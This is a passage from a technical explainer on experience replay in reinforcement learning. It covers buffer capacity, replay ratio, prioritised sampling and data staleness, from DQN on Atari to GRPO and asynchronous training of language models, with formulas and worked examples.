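# How reusing old data shapes what reinforcement learners come to rely on

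## How experience replay works, and what depending on data means

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, usually called an agent, learns by trial and error from rewards. At each step the agent observes a state (in a video game, the recent images on the screen), takes an action, and receives a reward (the points it scored) along with the next state. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy comes from a neural network, and training makes many small changes to the network's weights to raise the reward the agent can expect to collect over time.

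A program that learns to label photographs trains on a fixed collection, whereas a reinforcement learner makes its own training data by acting. The simplest algorithms use each piece of data once and discard it. Experience replay stores past experience and trains on it again, so the designer has to choose how much to keep, how often to reuse it, which parts to favour and how old it may get. Speed and cost heavily influence these choices, but the choices also determine which examples the network trains on and how many times, so they very likely affect what it comes to rely on.

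### The training loop

The standard example is the Deep Q-Network, or DQN. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained it on seven Atari games using only screen images and scores. Given a state $s$, DQN's value network outputs a number $Q(s,a)$ for each available action $a$. This number predicts the total reward if the agent takes that action and then plays as well as possible, with future rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step. The agent's policy is to take the action with the highest number, except for a small share of moves (10% after the first million frames) that it picks at random to keep exploring.

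Training repeats five steps:

1. The agent acts, and observes the reward and the next state.
2. It adds a record of that step to the replay buffer, the store of past experience. The record is called a transition: a state, the action taken, the reward and the next state. Once the buffer is full, each new transition overwrites the oldest.
3. The program draws a batch of transitions from the buffer at random.
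4. For each one it computes a target, $y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. If the game ended there, the target is just the reward.
5. It makes one gradient update, a slight change to the weights that moves $Q(s,a)$ towards $y$.

In step 4, the target includes the network's own prediction for the next state, because the true long-run value of a move is unknown. Suppose the network predicts 9 for a move, the move earns a reward of 1, the best prediction in the next state is 10, and the discount is 0.99. The target is then 1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9. The gap between prediction and target, here 1.9, is called the temporal-difference (TD) error.

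Mnih and colleagues contrast this with supervised learning, where the targets are fixed before learning begins. In DQN, every update to the weights also shifts the targets for other transitions. An error in one prediction can spread to neighbouring predictions, and the network must keep fitting new targets throughout training. Its remaining ability to fit new data or targets is called plasticity. Later versions of DQN reduce the problem by computing the targets with a second copy of the network that is updated only occasionally.

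### Why designers added a replay buffer

Replay predates DQN by two decades. In *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching*, Lin (1992) trained small networks to control an agent in a simulated world of 25 by 25 cells, where it had to collect food and escape four moving enemies. Learning algorithms at the time used each experience to adjust the network once, then discarded it. Lin thought this wasteful, because some experiences are rare and others, such as those that involve damage, are undesirable to repeat. Storing experiences and presenting them again made the agents learn markedly faster, but after 300 practice environments Lin found no significant difference in final performance between agents with and without replay.

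Lin's paper contains early forms of most of the choices that designers still argue about. After each play, the agent replayed past episodes, with the number falling from 12 to 4 as training went on. It drew them from the most recent 100, with newer episodes exponentially more likely to be chosen, and skipped any recorded action that the current policy would be unlikely to take. Lin also warned against replaying an experience as often as possible. For example, if an action brings a heavy penalty 80% of the time and no penalty otherwise, an agent that has just escaped the penalty and trains on that experience many times will come to predict that the action is harmless. Lin added the condition that the laws of the environment should not change quickly, since otherwise old experiences mislead.

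DQN also used replay to stabilize training. Researchers had known since the 1990s that combining this kind of value learning with neural networks could make the predictions diverge, or grow without limit, and most had turned to simpler linear predictors. Mnih and colleagues saw two causes that replay could address. First, consecutive frames of a game are very similar, so a network that trains on them in order gets a long run of nearly identical examples. Drawing examples at random breaks up the run. Second, the policy affects which data the agent collects, and that data in turn changes the policy. If the best-looking action is to move left, the agent soon has mostly data from the left-hand side of the screen, and if the preference switches to moving right, the data shifts to the right-hand side. Training from a large buffer averages over many past versions of the policy, which dampens these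 swings.

The drawback of this second job is that a DQN agent trains almost entirely on off-policy data, which comes from an earlier or different policy, and not on on-policy data, which comes from the current one. Training still works because the program recomputes the target in step 4 each time it draws a transition, so an old transition gets as current a target as a new one. The record of what happened in the game also stays true, but the agent may no longer visit such states, in which case predicting well there is of no use.

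### Capacity, replay ratio, priority and staleness

Four choices describe how an algorithm treats its old data. For DQN the usual numbers come from the version that appeared in *Nature* in 2015, which made one update for every four steps. (The 2013 algorithm made one after every step.)

Replay capacity is the number of transitions the buffer can hold. DQN's buffer can hold one million, and Fedus, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020) noted in *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* that work building on DQN had often kept that number.

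The replay ratio is the number of gradient updates per newly collected transition, so one update every four steps gives a ratio of 0.25. With a high ratio, the learner learns more from each step but risks primacy bias, the tendency to overfit its earliest data and then fail to use later data. One remedy is a reset, which re-initialises some or all of the weights while keeping the buffer.

Staleness, which Fedus and colleagues call age, is the number of learner updates made between generating a piece of data and training on it. They use the age of the oldest transition in the buffer as a rough measure of how far the data has drifted from the current policy, but note that this fails if, for instance, the policy keeps cycling through a few behaviors.

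Priority is about which stored data gets drawn. DQN draws uniformly, and Mnih and colleagues themselves called this limited, because it gives an important transition no more weight than a dull one. Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, replaced it with a rule that favours transitions with a large TD error. Transition $i$ gets a priority $p_i$, which in one variant is the size of its last TD error plus a small constant, and the program draws it with probability

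$$P(i) = \frac{p_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_k p_k^{\alpha}}.$$

With $\alpha = 0$ the draw is uniform. This variant uses $\alpha = 0.6$, which makes a transition with ten times the error of another about four times as likely to be drawn. New transitions enter at the highest priority so that each gets at least one early chance of being drawn. Drawing some data more often biases what the network converges to, so the method shrinks the updates from transitions it over-samples.

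The correction in prioritised replay is also called importance sampling, but it corrects for uneven draws from the buffer. From here on, "importance weight" always means the probability of an action under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. This weight corrects for data that came from another policy.

These settings determine how old the replayed data gets and how often each transition is used. A transition stays in a full buffer of capacity $N$ until $N$ newer ones have arrived. With a replay ratio of $\rho$, the learner makes $\rho N$ updates in that time. DQN's oldest data is therefore 0.25 × 1,000,000 = 250,000 updates old, and the data it draws is about 125,000 updates old on average. Each update draws a batch of $B$ transitions out of $N$, so the learner uses each transition an expected $\rho N \times B/N = \rho B$ times. For DQN's batch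 of 32, this is 8, the figure Schaul and colleagues give.

Once the buffer is full, its capacity cancels out, so a bigger buffer spreads the same average number of uses per transition over a longer time. While the buffer is still filling, the earliest transitions get extra draws. Prioritized sampling distributes draws unequally, but the average is still eight because the numbers of draws and arrivals don't change.

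The table applies the same arithmetic to four combinations from the grid that Fedus and colleagues tested, with the batch fixed at 32.

| Replay capacity | Replay ratio | Age of oldest data (updates) | Average draws per transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 (DQN) | 0.25 | 250,000 | 8 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.25 | 2,500,000 | 8 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.025 | 250,000 | 0.8 |
| 100,000 | 2.5 | 250,000 | 80 |

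Enlarging the buffer without changing anything else also makes the data older. If the buffer is ten times larger, keeping the data from getting older takes ten times as much new experience per update, and the learner then never uses many of the transitions. DQN randomly draws each transition 8 times on average, so only about one in 3,000 leaves the buffer unused, but at an average of 0.8 draws about 45% do.

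### The same loop in language models

Developers now use reinforcement learning to train large language models that have already learned from ordinary text. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, explain how the standard reinforcement learning terms apply. The policy is the language model itself. The state is the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the next state is the old one with that token added. The reward normally arrives only at the end, for the whole response, so the natural unit of data is the rollout, which is one complete response or episode that a policy generates. A replay buffer for language models therefore stores rollouts.

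A common algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt the model samples a group of responses. Something then scores them. In DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a well-known application of GRPO to reasoning, this was a rule-based verifier: a program that compares the final answer of a mathematics problem with the known solution, or runs submitted code against test cases. GRPO turns each score $r_i$ into an advantage by comparing it with the rest of the group:

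$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

If 4 of 16 responses are correct and correctness scores 1, each correct response has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are right, or all wrong, the model learns nothing from the group. The update makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as the model becoming more like the answers marked correct. The method uses no value network and no target built from the model's own predictions.

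GRPO accounts for old data with an importance weight, which is a response's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The objective multiplies each advantage by this weight and clips the result. Clipping stops further updates from an above-average response once its probability has risen by more than a set fraction, and from a below-average response once its probability has fallen by more than that fraction. For data from the current policy, the weight is exactly 1 and clipping has no effect.

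The amount of reuse varies in practice, but the contrast with DQN is large. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 responses per question and made a single update after each round of sampling, so all of its data was fresh. *DeepSeek-R1* generated 8,192 responses per round, 16 per question, split them at random into 16 batches, and trained on each batch once. The last batch was therefore 15 updates old when it was used. Papers on language models often count samples trained on per new sample, and by that measure the ratio is 1 for R1 and 8 for DQN. The difference in staleness, 15 updates against 250,000, is far bigger, though an update to a large language model is hardly comparable to an update to a small game-playing network.

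Staleness also arises in language-model training when no one has decided to reuse data. Responses differ greatly in length, so a system that alternates between sampling and training leaves hardware idle until the slowest response is done. Many newer systems therefore sample and train at the same time. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes workers that keep generating with their own local copy of the policy, while the learner updates whenever enough finished rollouts have come in and then publishes new weights. The learner may have updated the policy several times before it trains on a given response. GRPO makes the wait longer because it cannot compute an advantage until every response in the group is complete, a drawback that *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticizes.

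Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, split the lag into two parts. Generation staleness builds up while the model is writing a response, and waiting staleness builds up while the finished response sits in the pool. If version 10 of the model wrote the first half of a response, version 12 wrote the rest, and the learner trained on it at version 15, then the response has, averaged over its tokens, a generation staleness of 1 and a waiting staleness of 3, for a total of 4. Li and colleagues caution, much as with cycling policies in DQN, that a long response can span several versions even though the newest version would have written its opening with nearly the same probabilities, and that a filter that rejects data by age alone will tend to throw out harder problems, because their responses are longer.

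An old rollout goes out of date in a way that an old transition in DQN's buffer does not, because the rollout's advantage compares the response with others from the same older model. The verifier's score remains correct, but a response that beat a group of weak responses keeps its positive advantage even if the current model would usually do better.

### Three things "depends on" can mean

A learner can depend on its data in three quite different ways, and each calls for its own test.

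A learner relies on particular data if it would have turned out differently, or learned more slowly, with other data or with the same data in another order. We can test this by swapping, removing or reordering some of the data, keeping the rest of the set-up the same, and training again. Schaul and colleagues tested the effect of order in a toy environment with a chain of $n$ states, where one wrong action ends the episode and the only reward lies at the far end. Random play reaches the reward with probability $2^{-n}$, so the memory holds one success among many failures. Two agents learned from the same memory. One drew transitions at random, and the other used an oracle that always picked the transition whose replay would most reduce the overall error. The agent with the oracle needed exponentially fewer updates. The researchers deliberately exaggerated the effect by choosing a representation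 in which nothing learned in one state carries over to the next, and no real system has such an oracle. Both agents were also learning the same values, so the order affected only how long learning took.

Whether an agent relies on particular features or familiar states depends on what its trained network uses. The network may predict well in states it has replayed thousands of times because of some detail that happens to hold there. This can't be detected from its training score, so the agent has to be tested elsewhere, as Lin did in 1992. After every 20 practice environments, the agents played 50 they had never seen, with learning switched off, and all of the published learning curves come from those unseen environments. Replay sped up learning there without lowering the final scores, which is some evidence that it did not cause heavy overfitting, at least at 4 to 12 replayed episodes per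 play. The test was mild, however, because the same random generator produced the practice and test environments, so an agent could pass while relying on regularities that the generator put into all of them.

Finally, the training process itself may rely on fresh data. Researchers can test this by training on older data and checking whether learning slows, stalls or collapses. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model with eight billion parameters, on data up to $k$ updates old and compared several values of $k$ with fully on-policy training. Larger values slowed progress over the first 400 steps, most of all at $k = 8$. Because $k$ is only a maximum, the typical response may have been much fresher. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) controls staleness more directly, by setting how many updates the learner makes before its weights are copied to the samplers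 again. *DeepSeekMath* ran an earlier, cruder version of the test, comparing fine-tuning on correct answers from the starting model with fine-tuning on correct answers from the current model. The two performed about equally well early on, when the models were still nearly identical, but the fresh data gave clearly better results later.

These kinds of reliance can conflict within one system. When Fedus and colleagues cut the age of the oldest data from 2.5 million updates to 250,000 in a buffer of ten million transitions, scores rose on most of their 14 Atari games, as expected if training benefits from fresh data. Scores fell sharply on *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, where rewards are very rare and agents trained only on data from recent policies did not seem to find them. With three runs per game, this evidence is only suggestive. It does illustrate why an experiment that only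 enlarges the buffer is hard to interpret, since the data becomes both more varied and older. Fedus and colleagues separated the two effects by varying capacity and age independently, but they left out the two settings with the lowest replay ratio because collecting that much new experience per update would have taken too much computation.

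## What the mathematics of reuse, priority and age predicts

Short calculations can predict some effects of these settings before training begins, such as how many times a learner will train on its earliest transitions and how quickly old data loses value as the policy changes. Each calculation relies on strong simplifying assumptions that can fail in real training.

### How often the learner draws early data

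Once its buffer is full, DQN samples every transition roughly the same number of times, but many algorithms for simulated robots never reach that point. Han, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Regularly Updated Deterministic Policy Gradient Algorithm*, noted that such algorithms often use a buffer large enough to hold every transition from the run. Nothing leaves the buffer, so a transition from the start of training can be sampled for far longer than one from the end.

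Write $r$ for the replay ratio and $B$ for the batch size. At step $t$ the buffer holds $t$ transitions, and under uniform sampling each has an expected $rB/t$ draws. Adding these up from step $i$, when transition $i$ arrives, to the final step $T$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}[n_i] = rB\sum_{t=i}^{T}\frac{1}{t} \approx rB\,\ln\frac{T}{i}.$$

Over a million steps, with one update per step and batches of 256, the learner draws the 1,000th transition about 1,770 times, the 500,000th about 177 times, and the last an expected 0.000256 times. The average transition is drawn 256 times, and all those from the first 37% of the run are drawn more often than that. The first tenth of the data accounts for a third of all draws, and the last tenth for half of one percent.

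Han and colleagues proved a version of this for batches of 128, where the earliest transitions in a run of the same length are drawn 1,147 times on average. *A Forget-and-Grow Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning Scaling in Continuous Control* (Kang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proves the same logarithmic growth and attributes primacy bias to it. Its motivating experiment used ten updates per step and batches of 256, which multiplies the figures above by ten.

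Kang and colleagues also argue that resets can't fully remove primacy bias, because sampling from the buffer still favours old data however often the weights are reset. The formula supports this only in part. After a reset at step $s$, the new weights are trained on every transition from before $s$ equally often, about $rB\ln(T/s)$ times. If the reset comes at step 400,000, each of the first 400,000 transitions is drawn 235 times after it, compared with 91 times for the 700,000th. The new weights are still trained more often on old transitions than on new ones, but most of the 1,770 draws of the 1,000th transition came before the reset and trained weights that it discarded.

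Kang and colleagues' remedy gives each transition a sampling weight that shrinks by a fraction $\varepsilon$ at every step. In a long run, each transition then gets about $rB$ draws, regardless of when it arrived. However, this works much like a smaller buffer, and they found that it can hurt final performance, so they added a minimum weight. The minimum undoes much of the correction. In their motivating experiment, $\varepsilon$ was 0.0001 and the minimum was a tenth of a new transition's weight, which a transition reaches after about 23,000 steps. By step one million, transitions at the minimum weight get about 92% of the draws. With $rB = 256$, the 1,000th transition still gets about 1,270 draws over the run.

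Equal counts aren't always worth pursuing, either. Han and colleagues collect data in blocks, taking $F$ steps in the environment and then making $F$ updates, which gives new data a larger share of the draws. If $F$ is the length of the whole run, the counts are exactly equal, but the untrained policy has collected all of the data.

A count of draws over the whole run also doesn't show whether the skew does any harm. Korniak, Czarnecki and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Non-Uniform Replay Matter in Reinforcement Learning?*, point out that such a count combines two things: which parts of the buffer the learner draws from and how much it draws. They call the number of transitions drawn per environment step, $rB$, the replay volume. If the learner samples uniformly from a million stored transitions, a new one is drawn an average of 0.26 times in its first 1,000 steps at a volume of 256, and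 2.6 times at a volume of 2,560. A high volume therefore gets recent data into training even when older data is drawn far more often overall. In their tests on simulated humanoid robots, favouring recent data helped considerably at low volumes and made little difference at high ones.

The way a sampler favours recent data seems to matter too. Korniak and colleagues compared three samplers whose draws were equally recent on average, and measured learning against uniform draws from a buffer of a million transitions. Drawing uniformly from only the latest 300,000 or so improved learning by 4.6%. A smooth tilt towards recent data, which can still draw any old transition, improved it by 12.9%, while an older scheme that concentrates more heavily on the newest data made it 41.4% worse. They measured how widely each sampler spreads its draws by the entropy of its sampling distribution. The smooth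 tilt matched a uniform draw from about 400,000 transitions, and the older scheme matched one from about 200,000. Average age is therefore not enough to predict the result, but three samplers are too few to show that spread alone explains the differences.

### Why learning speed can rise and then fall with buffer size

Liu and Zou (2017), in *The Effects of Memory Replay in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how buffer size affects learning speed in a simple game that differential equations can describe. An agent moves along a line in steps of 0.01, and the reward is a linear function of its position. The agent learns only the slope and intercept of this function. It starts at −5 and reaches +5 after 1,000 steps, as long as its estimate of the slope has the right sign. At each step it trains on a few transitions drawn from the latest $N$.

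If the intercept is already correct, the error in the slope shrinks exponentially. In Liu and Zou's equations, the rate at any moment is proportional to the average squared position of the stored states. At the end of the walk, a buffer with the last 100 states covers positions 4 to 5, and the average is 20.3. A buffer of 750 also includes the middle of the line, where the slope hardly affects the reward, and the average drops to 6.3. With all 1,000 states, it rises to 8.3. Even in this small problem, the rate first falls and then rises as capacity grows.

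When the slope and intercept are both unknown, a small buffer can also push one of them in the wrong direction, which Liu and Zou call overshooting. Their agent starts with an error of −0.1 in the slope and 0.5 in the intercept. These errors cancel at +5, so its prediction there is exactly right. Suppose it then trains only on states near −5 until it predicts them perfectly. Each update changes the slope five times as much as the intercept, so the agent ends up with a slope error of +0.09 and an intercept error of 0.46. Its prediction at +5 is now wrong by 0.92. The agent can't detect this error from its buffer, which contains only states near −5, where its predictions are correct.

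A larger buffer reduces overshooting but also changes the size of the average update, so the best capacity depends on the balance between these two effects. With ten draws per step, Liu and Zou found the smallest final error at a capacity of about 250. With 40 draws per step, a larger buffer was always better, up to the length of the run. They also ran the actual algorithm on the game, and the results closely matched the equations.

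The model leaves out most of what makes deep reinforcement learning hard. The agent's formula can represent the true rewards exactly, and the main analysis ignores future rewards, so the targets the agent learns from don't change. (A discount factor of 0.5 gave similar curves.) The policy also hardly changes, so the old data doesn't come from a worse one. *Policy as Data* (2026) addresses changing policies with a theorem about an actor-critic method, in which one network chooses actions and another estimates their value. This method learns from an average of feedback on past policies, so it is meant to fit old data too. Even so, a short buffer makes the estimates noisier, while a long one can bias them towards older policies. A buffer can therefore be too short or too long, as in Liu and Zou's analysis, but for different reasons.

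### Prioritised sampling as a change of loss function

Because prioritised replay biases what the network converges to, Schaul and colleagues scale the update from transition $i$ by a correction weight:

$$w_i = \left(\frac{1}{N\,P(i)}\right)^{\beta}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of stored transitions and $P(i)$ is the probability of drawing transition $i$, which is proportional to its priority raised to the power $\alpha$. With $\beta = 1$ the weights fully cancel the uneven sampling, and with $\beta = 0$ there is no correction. The method also divides all the weights by the largest, so they can only shrink an update. When priorities are proportional to the TD error, Schaul and colleagues start with $\beta = 0.4$ and raise it to 1 by the end of training. They reason that a little bias does no harm while the policy and targets are still changing, and matters mostly near convergence.

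The size of the bias follows from a result in Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2020), in *An Equivalence between Loss Functions and Non-Uniform Sampling in Experience Replay*. Under the usual squared loss, a transition with TD error $\delta$ moves its prediction by an amount proportional to $\delta$. If the learner also draws it with probability proportional to $|\delta|$, its average effect is proportional to $|\delta|\,\delta$. That is the gradient of a cubic loss, $|\delta|^3/3$. For other settings, the exponent of the equivalent loss is

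$$2 + \alpha - \alpha\beta.$$

If four transitions have errors of 1, 1, 1 and 9, the largest supplies 9/12, or 75%, of the summed error signal under uniform sampling. With full priority and no correction, it supplies 81/84, or 96%. The table also includes Schaul and colleagues' starting values, and shows the reward a learner would expect under each setting from an action that gave a reward of 10 once in four tries and nothing otherwise.

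| Sampling | Exponent of the equivalent loss | Share of the signal from the error of 9 | Predicted reward (true mean 2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 2 | 75% | 2.5 |
| Priority, $\alpha = 0.6$, $\beta = 0.4$ | 2.36 | 87% | 3.1 |
| Priority, $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ | 3 | 96% | 3.7 |

Minimising squared loss gives the mean, and higher exponents pull the prediction towards outliers. A prioritised learner would therefore overrate an action with a rare large reward and underrate one with a rare large penalty. Raising $\beta$ to 1 removes this error, but more training doesn't, because the cubic loss is smallest at a prediction of 3.7.

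Fujimoto and colleagues think this bias explains why prioritised replay had done poorly with simulated-robot algorithms, which generally use squared loss. DQN usually uses the Huber loss, which is quadratic for errors up to 1 and linear beyond that. For large errors, Schaul and colleagues' starting values then give an exponent of only 1.36, between 1, which targets the median, and 2, which targets the mean. The error of 9 would supply 25% of the signal under uniform sampling and 42% under priority. Priority still gives large errors more weight, but the Huber loss limits how much each one contributes. The cubic result is therefore a poor guide to the Atari agents for which Schaul and colleagues designed the method.

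Fujimoto and colleagues also proved that priority can reduce the variance of updates. If the learner uses the absolute error as its loss and draws transitions in proportion to their errors, the average update is the same, up to a constant factor, as with squared loss and uniform sampling. In the example above, a uniform draw with squared loss gives an update of 1 three times in four and 9 otherwise, for an average of 3. With priority and the absolute loss, every draw gives an update of 3 once the loss is rescaled. No other pairing of loss and priority has a lower variance for the same average. So the bias comes from combining priority with a loss that already gives large errors more weight, and a designer can avoid it by choosing the loss and the priority together.

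All of this assumes that the priorities are up to date, but the buffer stores each transition's TD error from the last time the learner drew it, because recomputing a million errors after every update would take too much computation. If a transition has a small error on its first draw, the buffer may discard it before the learner draws it again, even if its error has since become large. Schaul and colleagues give this as one reason to draw at random instead of always taking the largest stored error.

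The TD error also doesn't distinguish between outcomes the network can still learn to predict and those it never could. In the example of the occasional reward of 10, the errors stay large no matter how good the prediction gets, so a prioritised learner keeps drawing these transitions. The network's mistaken predictions for the next state add similar noise to the error.

Liu and Zou analysed a stronger form of priority in their line game, where samples are drawn in proportion to the squared error, which corresponds to an exponent of 4. It made overshooting worse when the buffer was small and sped up learning when the buffer was large. Trials of prioritised replay have had similarly mixed results, and Fujimoto and colleagues used uniform sampling with an altered loss to match its performance on a standard benchmark.

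### How old data shrinks the effective sample

In language-model training, the usual correction for stale data is the importance weight, written $\omega$. These weights make the update correct on average for the current policy, but they don't make old data as informative as new data. If the current policy differs a lot from the one that generated the data, a few samples get very large weights and the rest contribute almost nothing to the update.

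Ma, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning*, measure the loss with the effective sample size, which is the number of fresh samples that would give an equally reliable estimate. For $n$ old samples it is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + \mathrm{Var}(\omega)}.$$

Suppose the old policy chose between two answers with equal probability, and the current policy chooses the first one 90% of the time. The weights are then 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. Their average under the old policy is 1, as it always is, and their variance is 0.64. A hundred old samples are therefore worth about 61 fresh ones.

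Ma and colleagues relate this to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is zero when they are identical. Because the weights average 1, their variance is $\mathbb{E}[\omega^2] - 1$. The logarithm of $\mathbb{E}[\omega^2]$ is itself a measure of divergence, the Rényi divergence of order 2 ($D_2$), and it is never smaller than the KL divergence. It follows that

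$$\frac{n_{\text{eff}}}{n} = e^{-D_2} \le e^{-\mathrm{KL}}.$$

This is an upper limit, and the real figure can be much lower. For two bell curves (Gaussians) of equal width, $D_2$ is exactly twice the KL divergence, so the remaining fraction is $e^{-2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. If their centres are one standard deviation apart, the KL divergence is 0.5 and 37% of the sample remains, compared with the general limit of 61%. At two standard deviations, the KL divergence is 2 and 2% remains, compared with a limit of 14%.

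Long responses make the problem worse, because the weight of a whole response is the product of its tokens' weights, and the divergences add up. For small changes of policy, $D_2$ is close to twice the KL divergence, whatever the shape of the distribution. A KL divergence of 0.001 per token adds up to 2 over 2,000 tokens, which reduces the effective sample size to about 2% of the original. An algorithm can avoid the product by weighting each token separately, but then it doesn't correct for an older policy having generated the text before that token.

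To turn this into a rule about age, Ma and colleagues assume that the KL divergence grows in proportion to $\Delta$, the number of updates since the model generated the rollout. They then multiply each rollout's priority by $e^{-\Delta/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is a tunable constant. A rollout that starts with ten times the priority of a fresh one falls below the fresh one after about $2.3\tau$ updates. Without this kind of decay, a stored priority can keep an old rollout in heavy use long after the current policy has stopped producing similar rollouts.

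Ma and colleagues assume that KL divergence grows in proportion to age. They call this a heuristic, and it is probably the weakest step in the argument. In the bell-curve case, if a policy drifts steadily in one direction, the divergence grows with the square of age. A divergence of 0.5 after 10 updates becomes 2 after 20, which leaves 2% of the sample. Proportional growth would give a divergence of 1 and leave 14%. If the policy stops changing or returns to earlier behaviour, an estimate based on age overstates the loss.

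The effective sample size is an incomplete measure of what old data is worth because it depends only on the weights and ignores the rewards. A rare success on a hard problem counts the same as a thousandth success on an easy one. Clipping large weights, as GRPO does, reduces the variance but biases the update. The formula does not apply directly to DQN, which recomputes its targets and uses no importance weights. Data as old as DQN's would be useless to a method that relies on importance weights, unless the policy had barely changed.

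### How much reuse is best when new data is expensive

Generating rollouts with a language model takes a lot of compute. Ma and colleagues report that it often takes more than 70% of the training time for models that learn to use a search engine. Reusing rollouts reduces this compute, but old data may be less useful than fresh data. *Efficient RL Training for LLMs with Experience Replay*, a 2026 paper, treats reuse as a trade-off between the noise in each update and the compute it requires.

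In its model, each update adds $R$ new rollouts to a buffer of $N$ and trains on a batch of $B$ drawn from it. Four quantities matter:

- $y = B/R$ is the number of samples trained on per new sample.
- $x = N/R$ is the number of updates for which a rollout stays in the buffer, and so the greatest staleness.
- $\mu$ is the cost of generating one rollout divided by the cost of training on one.
- $\rho$, which no longer stands for the replay ratio, measures how strongly the errors of different rollouts are correlated. Correlation arises because early rollouts change the weights that go on to generate later ones.

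The variance of an update is at most $\sigma^2(x)\,(1/B + 1/N + \rho/R)$, where $\sigma^2(x)$ is the variance from a single sample and grows with staleness. A larger batch reduces the first term only. It can't make up for a small buffer, which limits the variety of the data, or for correlation among the rollouts in it. The cost of an update, in units of training on one sample, is $B + \mu R$. Since noisier updates mean that training needs more of them, the quantity to minimise is cost times variance. Written in terms of $x$ and $y$, that is

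$$J(x,y) = (\mu + y)\left(\rho + \frac{1}{x} + \frac{1}{y}\right)\sigma^2(x).$$

For a given $x$, setting the derivative with respect to $y$ to zero gives the best amount of reuse:

$$y^* = \sqrt{\frac{\mu}{\rho + 1/x}}.$$

If generating a rollout takes five times as much computation as training on it, $\rho$ is 0.1 and rollouts stay for 10 updates, then $y^* = \sqrt{5/0.2} = 5$, so the learner should train on each rollout five times on average. Using each rollout only once, with the same buffer, would need 80% more computation for the same guarantee. Training on each rollout 2.5 or 10 times would need only 12.5% more than the optimum, which helps because nobody will know $\rho$ precisely. With the same $\rho$ and $x$, $y^*$ falls to 1 once generating a rollout takes a fifth as much computation as training on it, and there is then no reason to reuse rollouts.

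The variance $\sigma^2(x)$ does not appear in the formula for $y^*$, but staleness still matters because the designer also has to choose $x$. Suppose that $\sigma^2(x)$ starts at its value for fresh data and grows by a fixed percentage of that value with each update of staleness. If the growth is about 3.3% per update, the best horizon is 10 updates. At 10%, the best horizon shrinks to about 5.4 updates and the best reuse to about 4.2. At 50%, they are about 2.1 and 3.0. On these figures, faster-changing policies seem to need a much shorter buffer but only somewhat less reuse. Real variance may grow faster than linearly, as the exponential in the effective sample size implies, which would favour even shorter buffers.

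The result comes from minimising an upper bound on how far training is from a point where small changes to the weights no longer help. The true optimum could be different. The bound also does not predict which of many such points the model reaches, or how it behaves with unfamiliar prompts.

The formula for $y^*$ also leaves out bias. Stale rollouts can push the weights in a systematically wrong direction as well as making the updates noisier. The theorem assumes that this bias grows at most in proportion to how far the weights have moved since the model generated the rollout. It also assumes that the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, shrinks towards zero as the computing budget grows, and the bias vanishes with it. Real training runs have a finite budget and a learning rate well above zero, so some bias remains. The proof also requires the product of the learning rate and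 the horizon $x$ to stay below a fixed limit, so doubling the time that rollouts spend in the buffer halves the largest learning rate for which the guarantee holds.

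## Experiments on buffer size, data age and who collected the data

Liu and Zou's equations predict that a buffer can be too small or too large, but their agent only had to learn two numbers. In *A Deeper Look at Experience Replay*, Zhang and Sutton (2017) looked for the same pattern in agents that had more to learn. They used three tasks: a grid world with walls, where the agent loses a point for every step until it reaches the goal; Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing; and the Atari game Pong, with the console's 128 bytes of memory as input instead of the screen. After every step, the agent trained on ten transitions from a buffer whose capacity was set between 100 and a million transitions.

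The best capacity depended on the learner. In the grid world, an agent that kept a separate value for each state and action in a table learned fastest with the smallest buffer, and more slowly as capacity rose to 100,000. An agent with a small neural network learned nothing with a buffer of 100, probably because it overfitted the latest few transitions and forgot the rest. It learned quickly with 10,000 but never found the best route with 100,000 or more. In Lunar Lander, the network did best with a buffer of 1,000 and failed with the two largest. The results in Pong were much like those in the grid world.

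Zhang and Sutton blame the harm from large buffers on delay. If the learner makes ten draws per step from a full buffer of $m$ transitions, the chance that it has used a new transition within $k$ steps is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right)^{10k}.$$

With ten draws per step, the chance that a new transition is replayed within 1,000 steps is 63% for a buffer of 10,000 and 1% for a buffer of a million. When the transition is rare and important, such as a first success, the delay also postpones the better data that the agent would collect after learning from it. Zhang and Sutton replaced one of the ten draws with the newest transition. Agents with large buffers then learned much better in the grid world and in Lunar Lander, even though nine-tenths of each batch still came from the same old buffer. The delay therefore seems to have done more damage than the old data in those two tasks. The change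 made little difference in Pong.

### Capacity and age on Atari

Zhang and Sutton's larger buffers also held older data. In 2020, Fedus and colleagues varied buffer size and data age separately, with three runs on each of 14 Atari games. Their agent was a version of Rainbow that adds four components to DQN: prioritised replay, multi-step targets, the newer Adam optimiser, and a network that predicts the whole distribution of future reward instead of its average. The table shows the median change in score relative to the standard settings, which were a buffer capacity of one million and a maximum data age of 250,000 updates.

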